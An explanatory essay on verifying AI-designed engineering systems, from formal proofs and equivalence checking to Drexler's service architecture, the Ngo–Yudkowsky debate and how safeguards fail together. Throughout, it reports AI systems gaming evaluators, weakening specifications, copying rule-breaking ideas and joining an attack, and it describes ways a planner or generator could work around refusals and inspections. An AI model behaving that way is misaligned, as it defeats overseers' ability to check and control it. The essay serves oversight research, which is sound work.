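Engineers have four main kinds of check, listed here in rough order of strength:

| Check | What it contributes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Scores many designs cheaply | Program faults and missing physics |
| Independent simulation | Catches faults that the other program doesn't share | Errors in shared equations or data |
| Physical test | Includes physics that nobody modelled | Rare events and untested conditions |
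| Formal proof | Covers every case in a mathematical model | Errors in the model or the specification |

Proofs and tests are hard to rank, and most important designs need both. A test might detect a bad batch of aluminium in a heat sink, which a proof can't do. For a processor, there are too many possible sequences of instructions to test, but a proof can cover them all.

An independent simulation should use a different numerical method and separately measured material data. It also helps to calculate something the first simulation left out, such as the extra force needed to compress the redesigned stent.

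Physical tests become expensive when failures have to be rare. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver intervening, and concludes that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But a car that failed exactly that often would still have a 37% chance of completing the test, so 95% confidence takes about three million miles without an intervention. The result may also no longer hold if other drivers get used to these cars and drive more aggressively around them.

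Theory can do a lot that testing can't. Dalrymple and colleagues cite estimates that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. As engineers learned more about structures, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Formal proof used to be too expensive for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), published in October with the formal-methods company Theorem, reports that the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. All are part of OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests programs for crashes by running them on huge numbers of generated inputs.

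The work had three steps:

1. The researchers turned each existing test into a mathematical statement about the compiled program: for any input under 64 MB, it exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.
2. Claude wrote a proof of the statement.
3. The core of Rocq, a proof-checking program, checked it mechanically.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude's no-crash proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test feeds data into a library, and that the work took a few weeks. The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed.

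These proofs cover far more inputs than any test could. They apply to a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, with a single thread and a fixed memory budget. They don't cover multithreaded programs, code loaded at runtime, faults in real hardware, or other entry points to the same libraries.

The property is also narrow. An image library could have a flawless no-crash proof and still turn every picture upside down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with such errors, where software breaks an implicit rule about how it should behave. They rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. Excluding them requires somebody to write the rule down. The October project did this in one case, proving that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows its published standard.

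### Proving that two circuits match

Chip designers already have a routine form of proof called equivalence checking. They use it when software has rewritten a circuit to make it smaller or faster and they need to know that it still does the same job. Suppose the original circuit computes

(a AND b) OR (a AND c)

and the optimised one computes

a AND (b OR c)

which needs two gates instead of three. The checker feeds both circuits the same inputs and adds a gate that outputs 1 whenever their results differ. It then asks a logic solver to find any input that produces a 1. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the circuits are equivalent.

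This example has only eight possible inputs, so anyone could try them all. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, which would take about 10²² years to try at a billion tests a second. A solver can often show quickly whether the two circuits are equivalent by comparing their matching parts. For circuits with memory, the checker typically matches their stored bits and proves that both circuits update them in the same way.

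Equivalence checking would suit a change like AlphaEvolve's removal of unnecessary bits from a TPU circuit, and it works the same way whether a person or an opaque AI made the change. But if the original circuit contains a mistake, a new version that passes the check will contain it too. A proof of logical equivalence also doesn't show that signals arrive on time, that the chip stays cool or that the factory makes it correctly.

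If there is no trusted original to compare a design against, engineers can prove individual properties of the design instead. RTLPrecheck's *BOOM RISC-V Out-of-Order Core* (2026) reports automatically proving 1,732 of 1,784 properties of a processor in 46 minutes. In a demonstration, RTLPrecheck's developers planted a three-line bug that made the processor hang when two rare events happened in the same clock cycle, and simulation never triggered it.

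### When the specification is wrong

A powerful search can exploit mistakes in a specification just as it exploits mistakes in a simulator. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a language model that had to translate the deliberately false statement "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51" into formal mathematics. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The model specified that x was a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable.

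When researchers asked Claude for a formal model of the agreement method in Etcd, a widely used database, it essentially reproduced the specification from the method's original research paper. The result passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading models, such specifications scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on matching the real software. Tolmach and Klaus note that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove.

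People therefore need to review what the prover had to prove, but they can leave the proof to the checker. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to the reference software for Signal, an encrypted messaging service. A human-guided agent wrote the specifications, and other agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof without supervision. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, equal to 0.4% of the proofs' length. This is a good answer to Drexler's question of how people might use a superintelligent theorem prover. The prover can be completely opaque and untrusted, because a small checker rejects every invalid proof.

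Formal verification can still miss mistakes. Gunton describes the verification of circuit components in SP1 Hypercube, software that proves a program ran correctly. The work established strong properties for some parts, but reviewers later found gaps beyond the known limitations. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, recommends that developers state exactly what they verified and what they assumed, and that they resist simplifying the claim for a wider audience.

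### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this kind of assurance from software to AI systems that affect the physical world. Their framework, Guaranteed Safe AI, has three parts:

- The world model predicts what would happen as a result of the AI system's output.
- The safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of harm, showing how well the system satisfies the specification according to the world model.

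For the heat sink, the world model would consist of equations for heat and airflow, with error margins. The specification would require a base temperature below 90°C in every listed condition, and the verifier would try to prove that the design meets this requirement. The check doesn't depend on how the design system works, so it fits Drexler's assumption that the systems are opaque. The verifier would also approve a well-designed weapon if the specification allowed one.

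Dalrymple and colleagues also require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, which reduces the pressure to keep optimising. A search that stops at the first design below 85°C gives the generator far fewer chances to find a fault than one that looks for the coolest possible design.

The obvious objection is that the physical world is too complicated for anyone to build an accurate enough model of it, or to show that they have. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies:

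1. The model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a guarantee proved over n steps should hold in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.
2. The most worrying AI systems are supposed to carry out complicated plans reliably. If that is possible, sufficiently accurate models must be possible too.
3. Every safety method relies on assumptions about the world. A world model makes those assumptions explicit.

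The first reply is the most useful to an engineer, but it depends on knowing ε. With ε at one in a million and 100,000 steps, the guarantee holds with about 90% probability. If ε is really ten times larger, the probability drops to 37%. Engineers have to estimate ε from experiments, and a novel design may operate outside the conditions they tested, so measuring the model's error raises the same difficulty as validating the model. The second reply doesn't help much with bridges and heat sinks, which can fail even when no clever planner is involved. The third reply is correct, but an explicit assumption can still be false.

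The objection is much weaker for a heat sink than for an AI system that deals with people or the economy, because engineers have well-tested equations for heat flow and can build a prototype in a week. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models that people can also analyse formally, and cites earlier work that measures the error a simplified model introduces. The proposal is only a research programme so far, and someone would still have to validate the models in the conditions where a design will operate.

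Dalrymple and colleagues point out that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. Operators may have withheld biological knowledge from the specialist that chooses a heat sink's coating, so another evaluator or a person has to check the coating for toxicity.

### Designs that nobody can explain

Some designs pass every test although engineers can't explain why they work. Such designs often come from inverse design, which starts from the behaviour an engineer wants and searches for a shape that produces it. In December 2024, Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University and its collaborators published a paper in *Nature Communications* that used this method to design the metal structures in high-frequency wireless chips. Engineers normally assemble these structures from familiar elements such as coils and straight lines. The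 algorithm could place metal almost anywhere, and a neural network predicted how each pattern would behave. The resulting shapes look random, and Sengupta said that people can't really understand them but that they can work better than conventional designs.

A reviewer can still find out a good deal about such a structure:

- A full electromagnetic simulation can confirm or contradict the neural network's prediction.
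- Conservation of energy sets a limit. If an unpowered structure receives 10 milliwatts and the simulation shows it sending out 12, the simulation is wrong.
- Shifting each edge by as much as the factory might misplace it shows whether performance depends on impossible precision.
- Measurements on several finished chips show how the design behaves across the intended range of frequencies and temperatures.

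Testing a design on several chips is better than testing it on one, because a search can exploit a physical test too. In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved a circuit on a programmable chip to tell two tones apart, scoring every candidate on the real hardware. The final circuit worked, but some cells that had no connection to the output affected the result. The circuit did worse when he moved it to another part of the same chip, because the search had exploited quirks in one small area of silicon.

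A digital circuit can hide more faults than a wireless structure made of metal shapes can. Suppose an unexplained circuit misbehaves only when it receives one particular 64-bit number. At a billion tests a second, trying every number would take about 585 years. Comparing the circuit with a trusted reference by equivalence checking would reveal the difference without anyone having to understand the new circuit. If a wireless structure has no such reference, the reviewer has only simulations and measurements, so its users should keep it within the range of conditions the reviewer tested.

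## Judging whether the assembled system has become an agent

A good heat sink passes the same checks whether it came from a simple search program or from a system with plans of its own. A reviewer therefore has to judge the design system separately from its designs. The difficulty is that choosing fins to lower a temperature and choosing allies to win a war are both searches for means to an end, and Drexler puts them on one continuum. Three invented jobs give an idea of the slope:

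| Job | What the search can vary | What the score depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Cool one power module | The shape of a heat sink | Simulated temperature |
| Cool a factory for ten years | Equipment, layout, maintenance schedule | Predicted cost, including how often staff clean the filters |
| Keep the factory's motors running | Purchases, contracts, staffing, shutdown rules | Recorded running time |

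The search procedure could be the same in all three jobs. The heat-sink job requires no knowledge of people, and the ten-year job requires a little. In the motor job, anyone who can order a shutdown is an obstacle to a high score.

### Whether a strong search is dangerous in itself

In September 2021, Ngo held a series of written conversations with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, about where the danger on this continuum comes from. Yudkowsky argued that a strong enough search for plans is dangerous whatever does the searching. His example was a malfunctioning time machine that emits whichever output will in fact lead to the most paperclips. The machine has no mind or desires, but if killing its builders would lead to more paperclips, it will emit an output that kills them.

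Richard Ngo, an AI researcher more optimistic than Yudkowsky, proposed a planner that only writes down plans for situations people describe to it. Yudkowsky agreed that such a system could exist and might be somewhat safer. But someone could give it a description of the actual world, and one extra command could then carry out its plan. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a forum post about the same debate, argues that the problem comes from the difficulty of the search, and that people often mistakenly look for it in the AI that decides or acts.

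Yudkowsky also argued that training a system on a narrow task doesn't keep its abilities narrow. A system that learns to drive red cars can very nearly drive blue ones, because the two skills are almost the same. He thinks engineering, science and outwitting people also have more in common than they appear to. A hard job contains many subproblems, and training will often find one set of methods that works on all of them before it finds a separate solution for each. Those methods may then also work on problems the system wasn't trained to solve.

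Ngo replied that people are good at seeking power because evolution selected for it, and that training on science would select for it much less. He suggested asking how much extra reward a system gets from modelling people, compared with getting better at engineering. Yudkowsky answered that evolution never selected for building nuclear power plants, and that this ability was a by-product of skills that helped our ancestors make hand axes and scheme against each other.

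This argument works well against anyone who expects a system to have only the skills its training rewarded, but it is weaker against Drexler's specialists. In Yudkowsky's own account, much of human generality came from competing to outwit other people, which required a model of other minds that people could then apply to themselves. A system trained on heat flow and materials would face no such competition.

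Yudkowsky didn't rule out a safe specialist. He thought it might be feasible to build a superhuman theorem prover that wasn't an agent. Asked whether an AI could be good only at designing nanosystems (molecular-scale machines), he answered "Perhaps, but not by default". He also described a less dangerous kind of system, which reasons about cause and effect in one preprogrammed domain that it didn't learn in a general way. Drexler's specialist also knows a single domain, but it learned that domain using an extremely general ability to learn. If Yudkowsky is right, removing that ability afterwards matters much more than Drexler suggests by making secondary distillation optional.

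### What the heat-sink search can reach

The heat-sink job can be written as

choose x in X to maximise S(M(x))

where X is the set of designs that the file format can express, M is the simulation and S is the score. A harmful plan can win only if the format can express it, the simulation predicts that it helps, and the score rewards the result. Persuading the customer to run the motor more gently would cool a real power module. It does nothing in the simulation, which contains no customer, and testing a million times as many designs wouldn't change that. The time machine is different because its search runs through the real world, where people are among the causes.

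This is the best reply to Yudkowsky's argument, and it works for the heat sink as specified. It stops working if any of the following is true:

- **The design file can affect the computer that scores it.** The search then includes the computer as well as the simulated heat sink. Sakana's kernel generator found a route of this kind when it exploited the evaluator's memory.
- **The score comes from the real world.** If operators rate designs by temperature readings from customers' factories, a message that changes how customers use their motors could raise the score.
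- **The generator knows more than the simulation contains.** The formula describes the job, and a learned generator could still have hidden aims that the job doesn't require.
- **The design itself has far-reaching effects.** Yudkowsky's nanosystems consist entirely of physical parts, but they would have to operate in the open world, where a specification would need to cover an enormous number of details.

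A developer might prefer to keep a broadly knowledgeable generator and train it not to think about deceiving its reviewers. If inspectors read every large design file, large files come back late. A generator that has learned to avoid thoughts about inspectors could still detect the delay, treat it as a scheduling problem and split its design into small files, which may escape inspection. These are ordinary problem-solving steps, and a generator trained to avoid them would be a worse engineer. In the heat-sink job, the generator gains nothing by splitting the file because its score doesn't depend on the delay. Removing the benefit of splitting files is safer than trying to forbid every thought that leads to it.

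The score may also depend on people through the user's approval. In his 2019 report, Drexler compares two ways to score advice. Let V be the value of a design if the user builds it and P the chance that the user accepts it.

| Invented designs | V | P | Score by expected result, P × V | Score assuming acceptance, V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain explanation | 10 | 50% | 5.0 | 10 |
| Flattering explanation | 8 | 90% | 7.2 | 8 |

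Scoring by expected result favours the worse design because its more persuasive explanation makes users more likely to accept it. If the score assumes that users will accept the design, a persuasive explanation doesn't raise it. Drexler adds that users will often want a choice of designs with different costs and risks, so the system doesn't need to push them towards one. Assuming acceptance removes the incentive to persuade only if operators also avoid training the chat interface on how often users say yes.

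### Comprehensive AI Services

The same report generalises the engineering system into what Drexler calls Comprehensive AI Services. Each service performs a bounded task, and one of them develops new services. Together, the services could eventually do anything that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) could do, without forming a single agent. Drexler says "comprehensive" is effectively equivalent to the "general" in AGI.

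He argues that, to design an aircraft, a general agent would need to contain the same functions as the modules of his 2015 system. Combining those functions in one opaque system hides them but makes none of them unnecessary. A builder who keeps them separate, as engineering firms do, gives up little and can inspect what passes between the parts.

Drexler also expects optimisation to keep each component focused on its task. A component that spends computing time on anything else is less efficient, so developers and automated selection will tend to reject it. No component in his design system has the task of improving its own structure or maximising some value over states of the world. The efficiency argument is convincing for activities that use time without raising the score, but it offers no protection against activities that do raise it, such as exploiting a simulator.

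The report doesn't claim that the result is always safe. It says there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and warns that connected services could develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. People could also ask the services to build a dangerous agent.

After large language models arrived, Drexler restated the idea as the open agency model. Generative models produce a variety of proposals, other models criticise the proposals to help choose among them, and separate agents carry out the chosen actions. The design is meant to work even if some of the models are unreliable.

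The specialists Drexler described in 2015 were safe largely because they lacked knowledge outside their task. A language model used to design heat sinks also knows about customers, politics and computer security. Operators can still restrict its inputs, outputs and memory, but they can no longer argue that it lacks the facts a wider plan would need. They have to rely instead on the critics and the connections between components.

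### Ngo's objections

*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), which Ngo wrote after several conversations with Drexler, describes the dilemma that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Ngo agrees that services will probably replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI. He also considers a system of services much less likely than a unified agent to cause an existential catastrophe. Most of his doubts are about whether such a system could remain both modular and competitive.

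One reason is that many tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his comments, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and update it as he went, and he couldn't see how separate services would share that work. He accepts that a powerful AI might have modules, but he objects to requiring people to specify the modules' roles and understand what passes between them, because systems that learn their own internal structure already tend to do better.

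Engineering is the most favorable case for Drexler's view because heat flow, strength and electrical loads have standard units, so specialists can exchange these values in short, fixed formats. But the redesigned stent and Design Conductor's processor both came from general models, which is moderate evidence for Ngo's view until somebody tries a team of equally strong specialists on the same jobs.

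Ngo also points out that people use the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need those faculties, it may take fewer resources to merge the services into one system that also picks up new tasks quickly, and that system would be the AGI that people worry about. Drexler's 2015 proposal partly answers this, because every specialist starts as a copy of the same distilled learner. Developers would build the common faculties once and teach each copy separately. They would still have to prepare and audit a curriculum for each new specialty, whereas a merged system could start learning without one.

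Ngo expects companies to remove people who can no longer improve on the AI's decisions, and eventually to give the combined system a goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it a more relevant threat than the others they discussed. His 2019 report argues that senior people will want to keep their authority, since an AI that can make excellent decisions can also offer them excellent options to choose from. This argument seems right for a choice of factory site, but less so for the thousands of small decisions that commercial pressure will push companies to automate.

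In a 2022 post, Soares, who moderated the 2021 conversations, gave a harsher version of the dilemma: either separate services lack the core of intelligence and don't matter, or one of them contains enough general intelligence to bring back the whole alignment problem. He was asking whether such services could save the world before somebody built a dangerous AGI. A company that wants better heat sinks can accept services that couldn't do that. But the second possibility still applies to its system, particularly to the module that divides up the work.

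### How connections could create an agent

Drexler's four traits of strong agency don't all have to be in one module. In an engineering company, the chat interface could supply knowledge of people, a planner could supply the plans, and a purchasing program could supply the means. A long-range goal could come from how the company scores and stores results.

**Feedback loops** can produce behaviour that looks purposeful even if no module plans it. Suppose a company stores designs in its catalogue in proportion to their sales, and the generator starts from stored designs. A few of the heat sinks tend to fail soon after their warranty ends, so customers buy replacements and those designs sell 10% more. If they begin as 1% of the catalogue, their share after n rounds is

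1.1ⁿ / (1.1ⁿ + 99)

After 48 rounds, they make up about half of it. Although the specialists are frozen and none has a concept of a warranty, the company has built a system that reliably makes products fail at a profitable time.

This loop can't look ahead, so it is much less dangerous than a strategist. If managers blocked one way of raising sales, it could find another only by trying variations and waiting for the results. But a reviewer who examined each module separately would find nothing wrong. Drexler recognises this difficulty when he recommends studying connected services as possible agents as well as engineering them to be stable and transparent.

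**Shared memory** lets one module build on what another has found. Coding agents in OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest used the public entries this way, copying one another's rule-breaking ideas even though they worked for different people and had no common plan. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another communicated and joined in an attack on another company's systems, though these were general models, not distilled specialists.

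Strong agency is most likely to appear in a planner that assigns subtasks. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* argues that such a planner would need superhuman planning ability, broad knowledge of the world and enough time to monitor complicated plans. If the planner had a goal, it could use the other modules to achieve it. Drexler would presumably divide the planner into bounded services too, but Ngo doubts that the divided system would be competitive.

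A builder can reduce the risk by making the planner stop once it has written its plan, so that the job goes back to a person if a specialist fails. A planner that watches the results and issues new subtasks will finish more jobs because it can work around each failure, but it can work around a safety reviewer's refusal just as easily unless the software treats refusals differently from failures.

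**Open-ended jobs** give the system a reason to keep going. A search for the coolest possible heat sink always benefits a little from more computing time, while a search with a fixed target gains nothing from more time once it meets that target. Drexler describes engineering goals as bounded in space, time and value, but they are bounded only if somebody writes the bounds into the specification.

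Training a system on short jobs may not keep it from pursuing long ones. Ngo suggested that an AI trained on experiments lasting hours or days might lose track of its task after a week or a month. But Yudkowsky recalled that Transformer-XL, an early language model, was trained on stretches of about 380 tokens and still worked on stretches of about 4,000. A company that relies on short training jobs for safety should test the system on much longer ones.

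### Measuring goal-directedness

Yudkowsky says one sign that something is pursuing a goal is that it reaches the same result in different environments. If a person gets food in one environment and then again in a different one, something in the person must be finding whichever actions lead to food. An operator could test a design system similarly by blocking its usual route to a result and checking whether it still reaches that result.

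This test alone would count any competent engineering system as an agent. It is useful only if it separates obstacles inside the engineering problem from limits on the system itself. If operators reduce the maximum width of a heat sink, a good generator will find another shape that stays below 90°C. Operators should worry if they reduce the generator's computing time and it submits extra jobs to get that time back.

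A numerical version asks how much an assumed goal helps an observer predict the system's choices. Suppose the system repeatedly chooses among k options, and a model that assumes goal U gives the option it actually chose a probability of p. The goal's score is

G(U) = average of log₂(kp)

With four options, random guessing gives p = 0.25 and a score of zero. Suppose a reviewer assumes that a generator's goal is low simulated temperatures and can then predict each of its choices with p = 0.9. That goal scores log₂ 3.6, or about 1.85 bits, close to the maximum of 2. If assuming a goal of more computing time gives p = 0.25, that goal scores zero. A reviewer would hope for this result, in which the generator strongly pursues its assigned goal and does not pursue computing time.

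There are several problems with this measure:

- Goals can overlap. Heat sinks with more fins may be cooler and also take longer to simulate, so a generator that wants cool designs would appear to want computing time. Reviewers need test cases in which the two goals favour different choices.
- Someone can invent a goal to fit any record of behaviour, such as the goal of doing exactly what the system did. Drexler notes that even trivial agents can meet the formal conditions for rationality. Reviewers should therefore write down a short list of simple goals before they look at the data.
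- A high score doesn't mean a system is clever. A thermostat's choices are almost perfectly predictable from the goal of keeping a room at 20°C.
- The score applies only to the situations tested, and a system that recognises a test could behave differently elsewhere.
- Testing one module or one job could miss a goal that appears only when the modules run together. In the warranty example, the generator would score zero for higher sales in any single job, and the pattern would become visible only over dozens of rounds.

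This scale is most useful for comparing versions of a system, such as before and after somebody adds a memory or a new connection. No score on it marks the point where a tool becomes a dangerous agent.

### Signs a reviewer can check

A reviewer can learn more from tracing the connections than from a single score. These checks apply to the engineering system in Drexler's appendix, with a planner added:

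| Sign | Module or connection | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| A specification has no target or limit at which work stops | Specification generator | Reject any job without both |
| Scores depend on sales, field readings or user approval | Evaluators | Trace every input to the score |
| A design changes how the simulation runs | Generator to simulation server | Score it again on a clean machine |
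| An old job gives a different result from the same starting state and catalogue | Any path to storage | Rerun a sample of old jobs |
| Stored designs drift towards a feature nobody requested | Curator and catalogue | Compare old and new designs for the same specification |
| Subtasks concern people, money, access or the system's own operation | Planner to specialists | Allow only listed task types, and log what the software rejects |
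| Work continues by another route after a refusal | Planner | Refuse some harmless test jobs and watch what it does next |
| A module repeatedly asks for more time, memory or a broader format | Module to operators | Count the requests and have a person decide |
| The case for a design changes with the user's personality | Chat interface | Present one design to several invented users |

A single sign of agency may have an innocent explanation. A different result from rerunning an old job could come from a change of processor, and a request for a broader format may be good engineering. Reviewers should look for a closed loop in which the system's score comes from the outside world, the system retains information about what raised the score, and it can act on the world again without a person's approval. If they find one, they should have the operators break it, even if every module has passed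 its own tests.

The chat interface and the planner deserve the most time. A simulation server running ordinary physics software needs much less, beyond checking that a design file can't interfere with it.

### Whether safeguards multiply

The open question that Drexler raises about independent safeguards matters because only independent chances of failure multiply. Suppose three safeguards each fail to stop a dangerous system 10% of the time. If they are independent, all three fail together in

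0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1% of cases. Now suppose a common cause defeats all of them 5% of the time. For each safeguard still to fail 10% of the time overall, it must fail in about 5.3% of the remaining cases. If c is the chance of the common cause and q is that remaining failure rate, all n safeguards fail with probability

c + (1 − c)qⁿ

For three safeguards, the probability that the system gets past all of them is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³, or just over 5%. This is 50 times the figure from simple multiplication.

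| Chance that every safeguard fails | Independent | With a 5% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Three safeguards | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| Four safeguards | 0.01% | 5.00% |

A fourth safeguard would barely reduce the total in the right-hand column. Halving the probability of the common cause to 2.5%, while each safeguard still fails 10% of the time, would reduce the total to about 2.5%. Operators should therefore look for shared weaknesses before they add more checks.

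Drexler's techniques have several weaknesses that could defeat more than one safeguard at once. A subject that nobody thought to put on the list of things to withhold can get past the curriculum filter, the questions put to the trained specialist and the reviewer's search of the logs. If the AI that produced the distilled learner left a hidden trait in it, every specialist copied from that learner may have the trait, including a learned evaluator meant to check the others. In his 2019 report, Drexler argues that deceptive collusion among AI systems would require "peculiar and fragile preconditions". This claim is more believable for systems with different origins than for copies of one learner.

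Some safeguards don't multiply even when they are independent, because they block different routes. Knowledge metering covers the curriculum, and checkpoint/restart covers the stream of jobs. If each fails 10% of the time, the chance that at least one route is open is

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19

or 19%. This also answers Drexler's question about measures that are weak separately but powerful together. Metering alone achieves little if the specialist learns about its customers from thousands of jobs, and restarting does nothing about facts that were already in the saved state. Operators need both, and they need a second safeguard on each route before any multiplication applies.

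Operators can estimate how often the three checks fail together by planting harmless but forbidden items in test curricula, job files and messages. Suppose they plant 1,000 items and run each one through all three checks. If each check misses 100 items and the checks are independent, about one item should get past all three. If 50 get past, the checks share a weakness, and operators may be able to identify it from those 50 items. Someone who didn't design the checks should choose the items, because the designers would also leave out of the test any subject they never considered.

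## Keeping the system narrow once it is in use

A company can build a narrow engineering system that passes every check, then make it broader a year later by adding memory or a web connection that customers asked for. The more the broader system outperforms the narrow one, the more tempted the company will be to do this.

### Why tools might become agents

The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that AI systems that act will displace systems that only advise. Part of his case is economic. As an AI system gets faster, the people who approve its work account for more of the total time. Suppose a heat-sink job takes 8 hours of searching and 2 hours of approval:

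| Invented times | Search | Approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 8 hours | 2 hours | 10 hours |
| Search 100 times faster | 5 minutes | 2 hours | 2 hours 5 minutes |
| Faster search, no approval | 5 minutes | none | 5 minutes |

With the original system, dropping approval saves a fifth of the time. With the faster one, it makes the job 25 times quicker.

People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. According to Gwern, by about 2007 human mistakes, including misclicks, were deciding more and more games.

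Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent, because it can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and which experiment to run next. He adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose only to answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It also compares only performance, so a company that counts the cost of accidents could still prefer the tool.

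Much of what Gwern calls agency would not trouble Drexler. A generator that chooses which heat sink to simulate next is acting in Gwern's sense, but is no closer to running a factory. But Gwern's list of useful actions also includes using long-term memory, outside software, large databases and the internet, and Drexler's techniques restrict all of these.

The forum post *Tools want to become agents* argues that a tool searching for the best plan should make good use of everything its owner has, including the tool itself, so the best plan may be to put the tool in charge. This could happen with a planner that has information about the company and its computers. A heat-sink generator can't output such a plan because its file format only describes heat sinks.

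Drexler's 2019 report forecasts the opposite. Customers want particular services, such as a translation or a design, within a given time and budget. A bounded service is easier to build and improve because developers can test it against its task. A general agent would offer customers little that a range of services could not. Drexler still takes the danger from agents seriously. A forum comment, *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, quotes him as writing that the importance of such concerns is "assumed, not debated".

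Customers can want systems that act for them without wanting systems that have long-range goals. Gwern would argue that people would rather be driven to their destination than get good directions from a map program. That is a good argument for a self-driving taxi, but the taxi's job still ends at the destination. However, a company selling thousands of these bounded jobs may want one system to manage them all.

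There is evidence for both forecasts. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 as a program that only answered in text. The company began adding web browsing and outside software in March 2023 and memory across conversations in February 2024, and by 2025 it was selling an agent that could operate websites. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that labs make AI systems agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. By contrast, the 2024 version of AlphaFold also handles DNA and drug molecules, but it still takes a list of molecules and returns a structure, which is what its users need.

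An engineering design system could stay narrow or become broader, depending on what its customers want. Someone who buys a heat sink design wants a file, as AlphaFold's users do, but a factory owner wants motors that keep running.

### Specialists against general systems

A company might also give up narrowness because general systems do the same job better. Narrowness is separate from agency, since AlphaChip acts within one narrow field and a general model can be limited to answering questions.

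In 2025, Michaud and colleagues wrote that the most competent AI system in any particular domain was a general one. The record is more mixed than that:

| Task | Specialist | General system | Cost or effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces programming contests, rating | o1-ioi: 2,214 | o3: 2,724 | Not comparable |
| 2024 programming olympiad, out of 600 | o1-ioi: 213 | o3: 396 | 10,000 attempts per subtask against about 1,000 per problem |
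| Mathematical olympiad, out of 42 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2: 28 (2024) | Gemini Deep Think: 35 (2025) | Up to three days for a problem against 4.5 hours for three |
| AIME 2026 mathematics, % | VibeThinker-3B: 94.3 | DeepSeek V3.2: 94.2 | About 3 billion active parameters against 37 billion |
| Protein structure, median accuracy out of 100 | AlphaFold 2: 92.4 (2020) | Usually runs a specialist program | Depends on the protein |
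| Stent redesign, reduction in strain | Tosca: about 10% | GPT-6 Astra: 32% | $19 of model calls, plus simulations |

The programming results come from OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the most informative comparison because it follows one family of models. The general model o1 had a Codeforces rating of 1,673. Extra training on programming raised it to 1,807, and hand-written rules for choosing among many attempts raised it to 2,214. The next general model, o3, beat the specialist without those rules, so the large advantage from specialising lasted only one generation. On the olympiad problems, o3 scored above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

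The mathematics comparison is less direct because the two systems faced different problems a year apart, and people translated AlphaProof's problems into formal language. But a computer could check AlphaProof's proofs, whereas human markers had to grade Gemini's. A company that needs certainty might accept a lower score to get proofs that a computer can check.

VibeThinker-3B is the best evidence that a specialist can be cheaper to run. It uses roughly a twelfth of the computation per token that DeepSeek V3.2 does, although the saving shrinks if it writes longer solutions. A company that runs a model millions of times would care more about this saving than about a few points on a test. But VibeThinker-3B needed stronger teacher models, so cheap specialists may depend on someone else paying for a general system.

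Specialist models still outperform general ones when the input is technical data in a fixed format, examples are plentiful and the answer always takes the same form. Protein structure prediction and weather forecasting both meet these conditions. Google DeepMind's GraphCast makes a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip. General models are better at handling unusual requests, writing their own analysis programs and applying ideas from other fields, all of which probably helped with the stent.

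Engineering design includes work that suits a specialist, such as predicting temperatures, and work that suits a general model, such as inventing a new kind of heat sink or dividing up an unfamiliar job. Commercial pressure to replace Drexler's modules will therefore be strongest at the generators and the planner, where a general model would also do the most damage to his design. None of these specialists came from a superhuman learner, and ones that did might perform much better.

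### Changes that would undo the design

Five upgrades would each look sensible to a product manager:

| Change | Commercial reason | Safeguard lost |
|---|---|---|
| Memory between jobs | The system remembers each customer's preferences and past failures | Every job starts from the same saved state |
| Internet access | It can find current prices, standards and parts | Operators control what the specialist learns |
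| General language ability in the generators | Engineers can discuss a design with the module that made it | Generators know little about people and receive no free text |
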